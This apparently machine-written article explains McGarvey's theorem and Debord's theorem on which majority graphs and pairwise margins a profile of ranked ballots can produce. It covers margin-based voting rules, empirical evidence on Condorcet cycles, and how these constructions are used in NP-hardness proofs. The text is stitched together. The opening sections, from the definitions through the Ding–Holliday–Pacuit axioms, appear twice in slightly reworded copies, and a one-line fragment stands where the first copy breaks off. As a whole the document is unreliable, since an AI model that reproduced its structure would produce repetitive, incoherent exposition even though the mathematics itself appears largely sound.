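# McGarvey's theorem and the construction of votes with prescribed pairwise margins

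## What do majority margins and majority graphs record?

McGarvey's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision. David McGarvey published it in 1953 in the journal *Econometrica*. Suppose that every voter ranks the same options from best to worst, and a separate majority vote decides between each pair. McGarvey proved that any pattern of wins, losses and ties can arise in those votes, even an incoherent one, although each voter's own ranking is coherent. In 1987 Bernard Debord showed which combinations of majority sizes can arise. Both proofs show how to construct the ballots, and theoretical computer scientists have since used these constructions to prove that many problems about elections are computationally hard.

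### Condorcet's three ballots

A candidate is an option that voters rank. A ranking orders all the candidates without ties, so abc means a first, b second and c last. A profile is a finite list of rankings, one per voter, possibly with repeats. The margin of a over b, written m(a, b), is the number of voters who rank a above b minus the number who rank b above a.

The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority voting in the 1780s. Three voters cast the rankings abc, bca and cab.

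| Contest | Voters for the first-named | Voters for the second-named | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | abc, cab | bca | 1 |
| b against c | abc, bca | cab | 1 |
| c against a | bca, cab | abc | 1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. No voter holds a circular preference, yet the majorities run in a circle.

The majority graph of a profile has one point for each candidate and an arc from a to b whenever m(a, b) is positive, so tied candidates have no arc between them. Writing each margin on its arc gives the weighted majority graph. If there are no ties, each pair of candidates has exactly one arc between them. Graph theorists call such a graph a tournament, after the round-robin competition in which everyone plays everyone else once. Condorcet's ballots give the smallest tournament that contains a cycle, with a margin of 1 on each of its three arcs.

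Cycles occur in real elections, though rarely and usually by small margins. In a 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, voters preferred Manigo to Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, Hutchinson to Resnick, and Resnick to Manigo. McGarvey's theorem is about which patterns are possible, while how often voters produce them is an empirical question.

In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) use the three-ballot cycle abc, bca, cab to rule out the innocent-sounding principle that a winner should still win if some of the losers or other winners drop out. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a three-way tie on these ballots, because the candidates differ only in name. If c withdraws, the principle requires b to remain a winner, but two of the three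 voters prefer a to b.

The weights record the size of each majority, which the arcs alone do not show. The same authors illustrate the definitions with nine voters, of whom two rank bac, three rank acb and four rank cba. Here b beats a by 6 votes to 3, a beats c by 5 to 4, and c beats b by 7 to 2. Without weights, this is Condorcet's cycle in the opposite direction, and the three candidates look interchangeable. The margins distinguish them, since c's only defeat is by one vote, a's is by three and b's is by five.

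Both graphs omit much of the information in a profile. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise contests but n! possible rankings. For five candidates, ten margins summarise a profile that may contain 120 different ballots, so very many profiles share each weighted majority graph. The constructions in this subject use this freedom, since they need to produce only one of the many profiles with the prescribed margins.

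### Three facts about margins

By definition, swapping the two candidates reverses the sign of the margin, so m(b, a) = −m(a, b). A construction therefore has to set only one number for each pair of candidates.

Parity is the real constraint. Let k be the number of voters and let p of them rank a above b. Rankings have no ties and leave nobody out, so the other k − p voters rank b above a, and

m(a, b) = p − (k − p) = 2p − k.

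If p of the k voters rank a above b, the margin m(a, b) is 2p − k, which is odd when k is odd and even when k is even. The margins in a profile of complete rankings are therefore either all odd or all even. A tie is a margin of 0, so a single tie means that the number of voters and all the margins are even. An odd number of voters rules out ties, so the majority graph is a tournament. Given k and the margin, the vote count is p = (k + m(a, b))/2.

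The parity argument requires complete rankings. A voter who ranks only a, leaving b and c tied below it, adds 1 to the margin of a over b and 0 to the margin of b over c, so the margins need not all have the same parity.

When two groups of voters merge into one profile, their margins in each pairwise contest are added together. A voter with the ranking abc contributes +1 to m(a, b), m(a, c) and m(b, c), and a voter with the opposite ranking cba contributes −1 to each, so together they contribute nothing. With any number of candidates, adding a ranking and its exact reverse leaves every margin unchanged and raises the number of voters by two. Condorcet's cycle with margins of 1 can therefore come from three voters or any larger odd number.

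Cancellation also allows something like negative votes. Adding a voter with the ranking cba changes every margin exactly as removing a voter with the ranking abc would. So if a calculation calls for "minus two voters" with some ranking, adding two voters with the reverse ranking gives the same margins.

With three candidates, two profiles have the same margins only if adding and removing opposite pairs turns one into the other. With four or more candidates, profiles can have the same margins without being related in this way. For example, if the voters with ballots abcd and badc swap their rankings of c and d, the ballots become abdc and bacd. The margins stay the same (a tie between a and b, a tie between c and d, and 2 in each of the other contests), although neither profile contains an opposite pair.

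### Rules that depend only on margins

A voting rule is margin-based if it gives the same outcome on any two profiles with the same margins. Some of these rules use only the arcs. Copeland's rule, for example, scores each candidate by wins minus losses, which gives a three-way tie in the nine-voter example. Others also use the weights, such as minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the same example, that candidate is c.

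Plurality, the rule that elects whoever has the most first places, is not margin-based. Four voters are enough to show it:

| | Ballots | First places | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile P | abc, abc, bac, cba | a 2, b 1, c 1 | a |
| Profile Q | abc, bac, bac, cab | a 1, b 2, c 1 | b |

Candidates a and b tie in both profiles, and each beats c by a margin of 2. The profiles share one abc ballot and one bac ballot. P adds the opposite pair abc and cba, while Q adds the opposite pair bac and cab. Neither pair affects any margin, but the pair in P gives one first place each to a and c, and the pair in Q gives one each to b and c.

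It would be natural to guess that every rule that awards points by position fails in the same way, but the Borda count does not. Under Borda a candidate earns, on each ballot, one point for every candidate ranked below. Candidate a's total is therefore the number of voters who rank a above b, added up over all opponents b, which by the parity formula is

½ · [k(n − 1) + the sum of a's margins over all opponents].

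The term k(n − 1) is the same for everybody, so the candidate with the largest sum of margins wins.

Most public elections with more than two candidates use voting rules that do not depend only on margins, so it is fair to ask whether a good rule should. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) regard depending only on margins as a mathematically natural property, but find it less clear that it should be a requirement in its own right. They break the property into axioms whose merits are easier to judge, covering rules with any kind of output, whether a set of winners, a ranking or a lottery over the candidates.

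A voting rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies two axioms, Neutral Reversal and Preferential Equality. Neutral Reversal requires that adding two voters with opposite rankings, who cancel out in every margin, does not change the outcome. Preferential Equality requires that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the outcome is the same whichever of them switches to ranking y immediately above x.

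One direction is easy, because neither an opposite pair nor the choice of which voter switches affects any margin. For the other direction, suppose two profiles have the same margins. Every margin has the same parity as the number of voters, so the profiles' numbers of voters differ by an even number. Adding opposite pairs to the smaller profile makes the numbers equal, and the vote counts in each contest then agree too. Any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours, so one can change the first profile into the second by making one swap in one voter's ranking at a time. Preferential Equality allows a voter to swap x and y if another voter, who ranks them next to each other in the opposite order, makes the opposite swap, as the voters with abcd and badc did. To ensure that such a partner exists, one first adds a large stock of opposite pairs in which x and y are next to each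 other, for every x and y. After all the voters' rankings have been changed, each contest has had equally many swaps in each direction, because the vote counts were equal at the start. A few more trades within the stock restore its opposite pairs, and Neutral Reversal lets one delete them.

The equivalence shows what someone who rejects margin-based rules must also reject. Plurality violates both axioms. A voter with the ranking bca and a voter with abc both rank b immediately above c. If the first voter switches b and c, b loses a first place and c gains one, but if the second does, no first place changes. A defender of plurality can say that this is right, since people know their favourite better than they know the order of the rest. The reply is that a ranking carries no information about strength of feeling, so inferring it from position alone is guesswork.

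Neutral Reversal seems to me the easier of the two to doubt.

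## What do majority margins and majority graphs record?

David McGarvey published his theorem in *Econometrica* in 1953. It belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision. Suppose every voter ranks the same options from best to worst, and a majority vote decides between each pair of options. McGarvey proved that any pattern of wins, losses and ties can arise, even one that doesn't fit any single ranking of the options. In 1987, Bernard Debord showed which combinations of majority sizes can arise. Both proofs show how to construct the ballots, and theoretical computer scientists have used these constructions to prove that many problems about elections are computationally hard.

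### Condorcet's three ballots

Candidates are the options that voters rank. A ranking orders all the candidates without ties, so abc means a first, b second and c last. A profile is a finite list of rankings, one per voter, possibly with repeats. The margin of a over b, written m(a, b), is the number of voters who rank a above b minus the number who rank b above a.

The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority voting in the 1780s. Three voters cast the rankings abc, bca and cab.

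| Contest | Voters for the first-named | Voters for the second-named | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | abc, cab | bca | 1 |
| b against c | abc, bca | cab | 1 |
| c against a | bca, cab | abc | 1 |

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. No voter holds a circular preference, yet the majorities run in a circle.

The majority graph of a profile has one point for each candidate and an arc from a to b whenever m(a, b) is positive. Two tied candidates have no arc between them. Writing each margin on its arc gives the weighted majority graph. If there are no ties, every two candidates have exactly one arc between them, and graph theorists call the graph a tournament, after competitions in which everyone plays everyone else once. Condorcet's ballots give the smallest tournament that contains a cycle, with a margin of 1 on each of its three arcs.

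Cycles occur in real elections, but rarely, and the known ones tend to have narrow margins. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, voters preferred Manigo to Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, Hutchinson to Resnick, and Resnick to Manigo. McGarvey's theorem establishes which patterns are possible, but not how often voters produce them.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses the three-ballot cycle abc, bca, cab against the plausible-sounding principle that a winner should still win if some other candidates drop out. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike has to declare a three-way tie on these ballots, because the candidates differ only in name. If c then withdraws, the principle requires b to remain among the winners, even though two of the three voters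 prefer a to b.

The weights record the size of each majority, which the arcs alone do not show. Holliday and colleagues illustrate the definitions with nine voters, of whom two rank bac, three rank acb and four rank cba. Here b beats a by 6 votes to 3, a beats c by 5 to 4, and c beats b by 7 to 2. The arcs alone form Condorcet's cycle in the opposite direction, so the three candidates look interchangeable. The margins of 3, 1 and 5 distinguish them, since c's only defeat is by a single vote, while b's is by five.

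Both graphs lose much of the information in a profile. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise contests but n! possible rankings. For five candidates, ten margins summarise a profile that may contain 120 different rankings, so very many profiles share each weighted majority graph. The constructions in this subject rely on this, since a construction has to produce only one of the many profiles with the required margins.

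### Three facts about margins

The definition implies that m(b, a) = −m(a, b), so a construction has to set only one number for each pair of candidates.

Parity is the real constraint. Let k be the number of voters and let p of them rank a above b. Rankings have no ties and leave nobody out, so the other k − p voters rank b above a, and

m(a, b) = p − (k − p) = 2p − k.

If p of k voters rank a above b and the rest rank b above a, the margin is m(a, b) = 2p − k. Since 2p is even, the margin is odd when k is odd and even when k is even. The margins in a profile of complete rankings are therefore all odd or all even, so one contest can't have a margin of 1 while another has a margin of 2. A tie is a margin of 0, so if any two candidates tie, the number of voters and all the margins are even. An odd number of voters therefore always produces a tournament. Together, k and the margin give the vote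 count, p = (k + m(a, b))/2.

The parity argument requires every voter to rank all the candidates. A voter who ranks only a, leaving b and c tied below it, adds 1 to the margin of a over b and 0 to the margin of b over c, so the margins need not all have the same parity.

Combining two groups of voters into one profile adds their margins in each pairwise contest. A voter with the ranking abc contributes +1 to m(a, b), m(a, c) and m(b, c), and a voter with the opposite ranking cba contributes −1 to each, so together they contribute nothing. With any number of candidates, adding a ranking and its exact reverse adds two voters without changing any margin. Any odd number of voters from three up can therefore produce Condorcet's cycle with margins of 1.

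Because opposite rankings cancel, adding a voter with the ranking cba changes every margin by the same amount as removing a voter with the ranking abc. So if a calculation gives "minus two voters" with some ranking, we can add two voters with the reverse ranking instead.

With three candidates, two profiles have the same margins exactly when adding and removing opposite pairs (a ballot and its reverse) turns one into the other. With four or more candidates, profiles can have the same margins without being related in this way. For example, the two ballots abcd and badc have the same margins as the two ballots abdc and bacd, although neither profile contains an opposite pair. In both profiles, a ties with b, c ties with d, and a and b each beat c and d by 2. The two voters have traded their opinions about c and d.

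### Rules that depend only on margins

A voting rule is margin-based if it gives the same outcome on any two profiles with the same margins. Some of these rules, such as Copeland's, use only the arcs. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by wins minus losses, so it declares a three-way tie in the nine-voter example. Other rules use the weights, such as minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the same example, that candidate is c.

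Plurality, the rule that elects whoever has the most first places, is not margin-based. Four voters are enough to show it:

| | Ballots | First places | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile P | abc, abc, bac, cba | a 2, b 1, c 1 | a |
| Profile Q | abc, bac, bac, cab | a 1, b 2, c 1 | b |

In both profiles, a and b tie, and each beats c by a margin of 2. The profiles share one abc ballot and one bac ballot. P adds the opposite pair abc and cba, while Q adds the opposite pair bac and cab. Neither pair changes any margin, but the pair in P adds one first place each for a and c, and the pair in Q adds one each for b and c.

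It would be natural to guess that every rule that awards points by position fails in the same way, but the Borda count does not. Under Borda a candidate earns, on each ballot, one point for every candidate ranked below. Candidate a's total is therefore the number of voters who rank a above b, added up over all opponents b, which by the parity formula is

½ · [k(n − 1) + the sum of a's margins over all opponents].

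The term k(n − 1) is the same for everybody, so the candidate with the largest sum of margins wins.

Most public elections with more than two candidates use rules that depend on more than majority margins, so one can fairly ask whether a good voting rule should depend on margins alone. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) regard this property as mathematically natural but find it less clear that it should be a requirement on voting rules in its own right. They break it into axioms whose merits are easier to judge, for rules with any kind of output, whether a set of winners, a ranking or a lottery over the candidates.

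A voting rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies two axioms, Neutral Reversal and Preferential Equality. Neutral Reversal requires that adding two voters with opposite rankings, whose effects on the margins cancel, does not change the outcome. Preferential Equality requires that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the outcome is the same whichever of them switches to ranking y immediately above x.

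One direction is easy, because neither an opposite pair nor the choice of which voter switches affects any margin. For the other, take two profiles with the same margins. Each margin has the same parity as the number of voters, so the numbers of voters in the two profiles differ by an even number. Adding opposite pairs to the smaller profile makes these numbers equal, and the vote counts in each contest then agree as well. Any ranking can be turned into any other by swapping neighbours, so one can change the first profile into the second one voter and one swap at a time. Preferential Equality allows a voter to swap x and y if someone who ranks them next to each other in the opposite order makes the opposite swap, as the voters with abcd and badc did. To guarantee such a partner, one first adds many opposite pairs in which x and y are next to each other, for every x and y. Because the vote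 counts were equal at the start, the swaps in each contest balance out by the end. A few more swaps among the added voters restore their opposite pairs, which Neutral Reversal allows one to delete.

The equivalence shows what an opponent of margin-based rules has to give up. Plurality violates both axioms. Suppose one voter ranks bca and another ranks abc, so both place b immediately above c. If the bca voter swaps b and c, b loses a first place and c gains one. If the abc voter makes the same swap, no first place changes. A defender of plurality can say this is right because people know their favourite better than they know the order of their lower choices. A critic can reply that a ranking does not record strength of feeling, and that inferring it from position is guesswork.

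There is a different reason to doubt Neutral Reversal. Voters with abc and cba disagree about every contest, yet they agree that b is neither the best nor the worst. That agreement matters to anyone who thinks that a tolerable compromise deserves credit, or that being nobody's favourite deserves a penalty, and a margin-based rule discards it. So Neutral Reversal is reasonable for someone who already thinks of an election as a set of two-way contests in which all votes weigh the same, but others have little reason to accept it.

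A construction for a margin-based rule only has to produce the right margins, because they determine the outcome. Under plurality, or under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, the margins do not always determine the winner, so a construction also has to control the candidates' positions in the votes.

### NP-hardness and reductions

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a fast algorithm can check. One example is whether three colours suffice to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take very long, but checking one is quick. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation that turns every input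 of X into an input of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then give a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Reductions chain together, so to prove a voting problem NP-hard it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-hard, such as three-colouring, into questions about elections. The translation must run from the known hard problem to the new one, which is easy to get backwards. NP-hardness is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists, but not a proof, because nobody has settled whether P, the class of problems with fast algorithms, is smaller than NP. Mathematicians have only just settled the algebraic analogue of that question. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the computer-checked proof that Anthropic released in November 2026. In a reduction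 to a voting problem, the translation usually has to write out every ballot, so it counts as fast only if there are not too many ballots.

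## How does McGarvey's construction produce any pattern of majorities?

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, needed only three pages to prove his theorem.

By McGarvey's theorem, any graph made by drawing arcs between candidates in a finite set, with at most one arc between any two, is the majority graph of some profile of complete rankings. Two candidates with no arc between them are tied. The limit of one arc per pair excludes no possible pattern of majorities, since two candidates can't each beat the other.

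Each pair of candidates has three possible results, a win for either one or a tie. Four candidates make six pairs, so the theorem covers 3⁶ = 729 majority graphs on four candidates. Of the 64 graphs without ties, only 24 match a ranking of the candidates, and the other 40 all contain a cycle. With ten candidates, roughly one tie-free graph in ten million matches a ranking.

### Two voters for each arc

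Suppose the drawing has an arc from a to b. List the other candidates in any order as x₁, x₂, …, xᵣ, where r = n − 2, and let two voters cast these ballots:

- a b x₁ x₂ … xᵣ
- xᵣ … x₂ x₁ a b

The two voters create one arc and leave every other contest tied. Both rank a above b, so m(a, b) = 2. Candidates a and b are each above every xᵢ on one ballot and below every xᵢ on the other, so their margins against those candidates are all 0. Any two of the xᵢ appear in opposite orders on the two ballots, so their margin is also 0.

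A quicker argument uses reversed ballots. A ballot and its reverse cancel in every contest, and the reverse of xᵣ … x₁ a b is b a x₁ … xᵣ. Swapping b and a at the top of the reversed ballot moves m(a, b) from 0 to 2 and affects no other contest, because b and a are neighbours.

Paul Erdős and Leo Moser, who later found a construction with fewer voters, called two such voters a couple. Their rankings agree on chosen pairs of candidates and cancel on all the others. McGarvey's profile has one couple for each arc. Margins add up when groups of voters merge, so if there is an arc from a to b, that arc's couple contributes 2 to m(a, b) and every other couple contributes 0. If there is no arc between a and b, every couple contributes 0 and they tie. This proves the theorem except when the drawing has no arcs, in which case a single ballot and its reverse are enough.

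### Four candidates in a circle

Take the pattern in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties with c and b ties with d. It has four arcs, so the construction uses eight voters. In the table, each couple's upper ballot lists the candidates outside the couple's arc in alphabetical order. An entry of +1 means the voter prefers the candidate named first in that column.

| Arc | Ballot | a over b | b over c | c over d | d over a | a over c | b over d |
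|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | abcd | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| a→b | dcab | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| b→c | bcad | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| b→c | dabc | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| c→d | cdab | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| c→d | bacd | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| d→a | dabc | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| d→a | cbda | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| | **Margin** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **0** |

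Each win is by five votes to three, and each tie is four to four. The two rows of each couple agree in exactly one column.

For Condorcet's three-candidate cycle, the same construction gives abc and cab for the arc a→b, bca and abc for b→c, and cab and bca for c→a. These are Condorcet's three ballots, each cast twice.

### The cost in voters

The construction uses two voters per arc. A drawing on n candidates has at most n(n − 1)/2 arcs, so n(n − 1) voters are always enough. That is 12 voters for four candidates, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. If the drawing has no ties, dropping any one voter leaves an odd number of voters, and the arcs stay the same because each winning margin changes from 2 to 1 or 3.

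The construction often uses more voters than necessary. The four ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc produce the same six margins as the eight above, and later authors found constructions that need far fewer voters when there are many candidates. For most purposes the extra voters do no harm, and because each arc has its own two ballots, one can add or remove an arc without changing the rest of the profile.

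The construction controls only the pairwise margins. In the four-candidate circle, every candidate is in the same position, with one win, one defeat and one tie. Yet on the eight ballots d has three first places, b and c have two each, and a has one, so plurality elects d. Candidate d wins only because of the arbitrary choice of alphabetical order.

### Beyond rankings and simple majorities

*Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) points out that majority voting puts no limits on what a group can collectively prefer if the group can be any size. Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* (2004) extended McGarvey's theorem beyond simple majority voting to a large class of rules for choosing between two options, including ones that give some voters more weight than others. The rule must treat the two options alike, extra support must never hurt an option, and no single voter may have too much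 power.

Shelah's *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* answers a question from Kalai about voters who need not rank the candidates. Each voter prefers one candidate in every pair, and these preferences may form cycles. The voters' preferences must come from a fixed set of allowed patterns, and renaming the candidates in an allowed pattern always gives another allowed pattern. Kalai asked when majorities of such voters can produce every tie-free pattern.

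Suppose each voter must choose from a fixed set of patterns of pairwise preferences, and that renaming the candidates in an allowed pattern always gives another allowed pattern. Shelah proved that such voters can produce every pattern of majorities exactly when some allowed pattern contains a candidate who beats more than half, or fewer than half, of the others. Rankings meet this condition because the top candidate beats everyone else. With an even number of candidates, every such set meets it, because each candidate has an odd number of rivals and cannot beat exactly half of them.

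The smallest case of failure has three candidates and voters who all have circular preferences. Only two circles are possible, a→b→c→a and its reverse, and the majority follows whichever is more common. So these voters can never produce a coherent majority, although voters with coherent preferences can produce a circular one.

### Possible patterns and frequent ones

McGarvey chose the ballots to fit the pattern, so his theorem gives no reason to expect cycles when voters choose their own. Evidence indicates that cycles are uncommon, and very rare in large political elections.

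Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues examined PrefLib, an online library of preference data, in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017). Its data sets cover films, sushi, Formula 1 results and real elections, each with 4 to about 44,000 voters. At the time, PrefLib yielded 354 majority graphs without ties. Of these, 294 (83 per cent) matched a ranking of the candidates, and the other 60 each contained at least one cycle.

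That share of 17 per cent overstates how often cycles matter. A single cycle puts a graph among the 60, even if the cycle involves only candidates near the bottom. Some graphs are also very large, and one has 240 candidates and therefore more than two million sets of three that could form a cycle. PrefLib collects whatever researchers contribute, so its proportions don't estimate a rate for elections in general. The count excludes another 185 majority graphs in PrefLib that had ties.

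For choosing a winner, it matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked several large sets of ranked ballots for Condorcet winners.

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 14 |
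| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 16,425 | 5,884 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the real elections had no Condorcet winner. The two American exceptions are the Oakland school board race and a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, in which Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Of the internet polls, 26 per cent had no Condorcet winner, but most polls were small (those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options), and ties are common in small polls. A tie at the top also rules out a Condorcet winner, so cycles caused at most 26 per cent of the polls to lack one.

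Ranked ballots exist for only a few countries, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like, and the researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. This happened in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru in 2011, but not after the researchers weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those far from winning, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099.

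Survey ratings are only indirect evidence of votes, and many respondents gave two parties the same score. To check their results, Barbaro and Kurella added small random amounts to the ratings to break the ties, and resampled the respondents 10,000 times per election. Neither changed the results much.

These numbers are low compared with a random electorate. If each voter picked one of the six rankings of three candidates at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time. Real voters don't choose at random. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rate parties lower the further the parties are from them on the left–right scale, so few people rank a centrist party last. In the eight ballots for the four-candidate circle, by contrast, each candidate comes last at least once.

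Their Dutch example from 2017 shows that a cycle can be unlikely even when contests are very close. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the two contests that involve the VVD would create a cycle, and the margins are only 15 and 8. But only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third help reverse both contests, and just 50 respondents did so. Sixteen more respondents could create the cycle if they all held that ranking, which is very unlikely in a random sample. Respondents with other rankings would either work against the cycle or help reverse only one of the two contests.

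### Why possibility is enough for a proof

McGarvey's theorem, which shows that every pattern is possible, is useful even if cycles are rare. Social choice theorists mostly use it to prove that no voting rule has a certain combination of properties, and computer scientists use it to prove that voting problems are NP-hard. A single awkward profile, or one family of them, is enough for either kind of proof, however unlikely it is in practice.

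Holliday and colleagues use McGarvey's theorem in a typical way to show that the Banks rule violates expansion consistency, the principle that a candidate who wins in each of two fields should also win when the fields combine. The Banks rule finds every group of candidates whose majorities form a ranking and that no other candidate can join without breaking the ranking, and it elects the top candidate of each such group. Holliday and colleagues draw a majority graph on seven candidates in which a wins in the field a, b, c, e, f and in the field a, d, f, g, but not when all seven stand. They don't write out any ballots, because McGarvey's theorem guarantees that suitable ballots exist.

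Their main argument requires more of the construction. They want to show that no rule treating voters alike and candidates alike can satisfy a weaker form of expansion consistency together with certain modest limits on ties. A computer can search through the rules that depend only on the majority graph, since a fixed number of candidates allows only finitely many graphs. To extend the result to all rules, they suppose that some rule F has the properties and define a new rule that applies F to a standard profile with the same majority graph as the actual votes. The new rule depends only on the graph. If it keeps F's properties, the computer search has already shown that it cannot exist, so F cannot exist either.

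McGarvey's profiles don't work as the standard profiles here. Renaming every candidate in the four-candidate circle as the next one along leaves the graph unchanged but changes the profile, because the eight ballots contain dabc twice and abcd only once. Removing candidates is also a problem, because deleting d still leaves eight ballots, while applying the construction directly to a, b and c gives four.

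Holliday and colleagues therefore start with one copy of every possible ranking, so every contest is a tie. For each arc from a to b, they take the ballots with b first and a second and swap those two. With four candidates there are 24 ballots, and each arc changes two of them, giving a margin of 4. In the circle, each candidate then has six first places, as the symmetry suggests. To deal with removals, they always begin with rankings of the full set of candidates and delete the unwanted candidates at the end. The method needs a very large electorate, with 3,628,800 voters for ten candidates.

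Needing that many ballots doesn't matter in an impossibility proof, but it would ruin a hardness proof, because the reduction has to write out every ballot quickly. McGarvey's n(n − 1) ballots are few enough, and Bachmeier and colleagues describe his theorem as the basis of most hardness results for rules that use the majority graph. These results may have little bearing on an actual election. Slater's rule chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest arcs. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but trivial when the majority graph already matches a ranking, as 294 of the PrefLib graphs do. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so these easy cases don't contradict the proof, but the proof doesn't predict how long a typical count will take.

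A more technical limitation is that every win in McGarvey's profile has the same margin, 2. This doesn't matter for Copeland's or Slater's rule, but minimax gives a four-way tie on the eight ballots. A proof about minimax usually needs some majorities to be larger than others, which means choosing the margins as well as the arcs.

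## Which exact margins can be prescribed?

McGarvey's method can produce unequal margins by repeating the pair of voters for an arc. With five copies of the pair for the arc from a to b, a beats b by 10 instead of 2, and no other margin changes. Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, determined exactly which combinations of margins are possible. The "net preferences" of the French title are margins.

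Suppose we want the margin of a over b to be a whole number m(a, b) for every two candidates, with m(b, a) = −m(a, b). By Debord's theorem, some profile of complete rankings has exactly these margins if and only if the numbers are all even or all odd. With three candidates, margins of 3, 1 and 5 are therefore possible, as are 300, 0 and 2, but 3, 2 and 5 are not.

The condition is necessary because every margin has the same parity as the number of voters. The surprising half of the theorem is that the condition is also sufficient. *Weighted tournament solutions* (2016), a handbook chapter, presents the theorem as the counterpart of McGarvey's theorem for weighted graphs.

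### Even and odd tables

Holliday and colleagues give the construction in two cases. When all the margins are even, they use w/2 copies of the arc's couple for each arc from a to b with margin w. These copies add w to m(a, b) and don't change the margin between any other two candidates, so the couples for all the arcs together produce the prescribed margins. The number of voters is the sum of the positive margins, or two if every margin is 0.

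Couples add only even numbers to the margins, so a table of odd margins needs one extra voter. This voter casts an arbitrary ranking R, which by itself makes every margin 1 or −1. Subtracting these margins from the prescribed ones leaves even margins, which couples can produce. Adding the ballot R then gives the prescribed table. The total number of voters is one plus the sum of the positive margins left after the subtraction.

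The choice of R affects the cost. Where R agrees with an arc of margin w, the remainder is w − 1, and where R goes against the arc it is w + 1. Let W be the sum of the prescribed positive margins and D the number of arcs that R goes against. The construction then uses

1 + W − n(n − 1)/2 + 2D

voters. The cheapest R is the ranking that Slater's rule chooses, which is NP-hard to find. Luckily there is no need to find it. A ranking and its reverse go against n(n − 1)/2 arcs between them, so one of the two goes against at most half, and the cost is then no more than W + 1.

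The number of voters needed grows with the size of the margins. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes this number as polynomial in the number of candidates and the margins. The dependence on the margins matters because a margin of a million takes seven digits to write down but at least a million voters to produce.

### Nine voters for a lopsided cycle

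Suppose a should beat b by 3, b should beat c by 1, and c should beat a by 5. All three margins are odd, so the construction starts with a single voter, say one with the ranking abc.

| Contest | Prescribed margin | Margin from abc | Remainder | Couples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 1 | 2 | one of abc, cab |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| c over a | 5 | −1 | 6 | three of cab, bca |

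Including the first ballot, two voters have abc, four have cab and three have bca. Six of the nine rank a above b, five rank b above c, and seven rank c above a, so the margins are 3, 1 and 5. If the first voter had cast cba, the same method would have used eleven voters.

The minimum number of voters is nine. No ranking satisfies all three of the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a". Each voter satisfies at most two and contradicts at least one, and so adds at most 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum m(a, b) + m(b, c) + m(c, a). The prescribed sum is 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, so reaching it takes at least nine voters.

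The construction sometimes uses more voters than necessary. If 100 voters all cast abc, each of the three margins is 100, but producing the same margins with separate pairs of voters for each arc takes 300 voters.

### When only the order of the margins matters

Minimax and several other rules depend only on how the margins compare with one another. The parity condition doesn't matter for these rules, because doubling every margin makes them all even and preserves their order. For example, margins of 3, 2 and 5 violate the condition, but they can be replaced by 6, 4 and 10.

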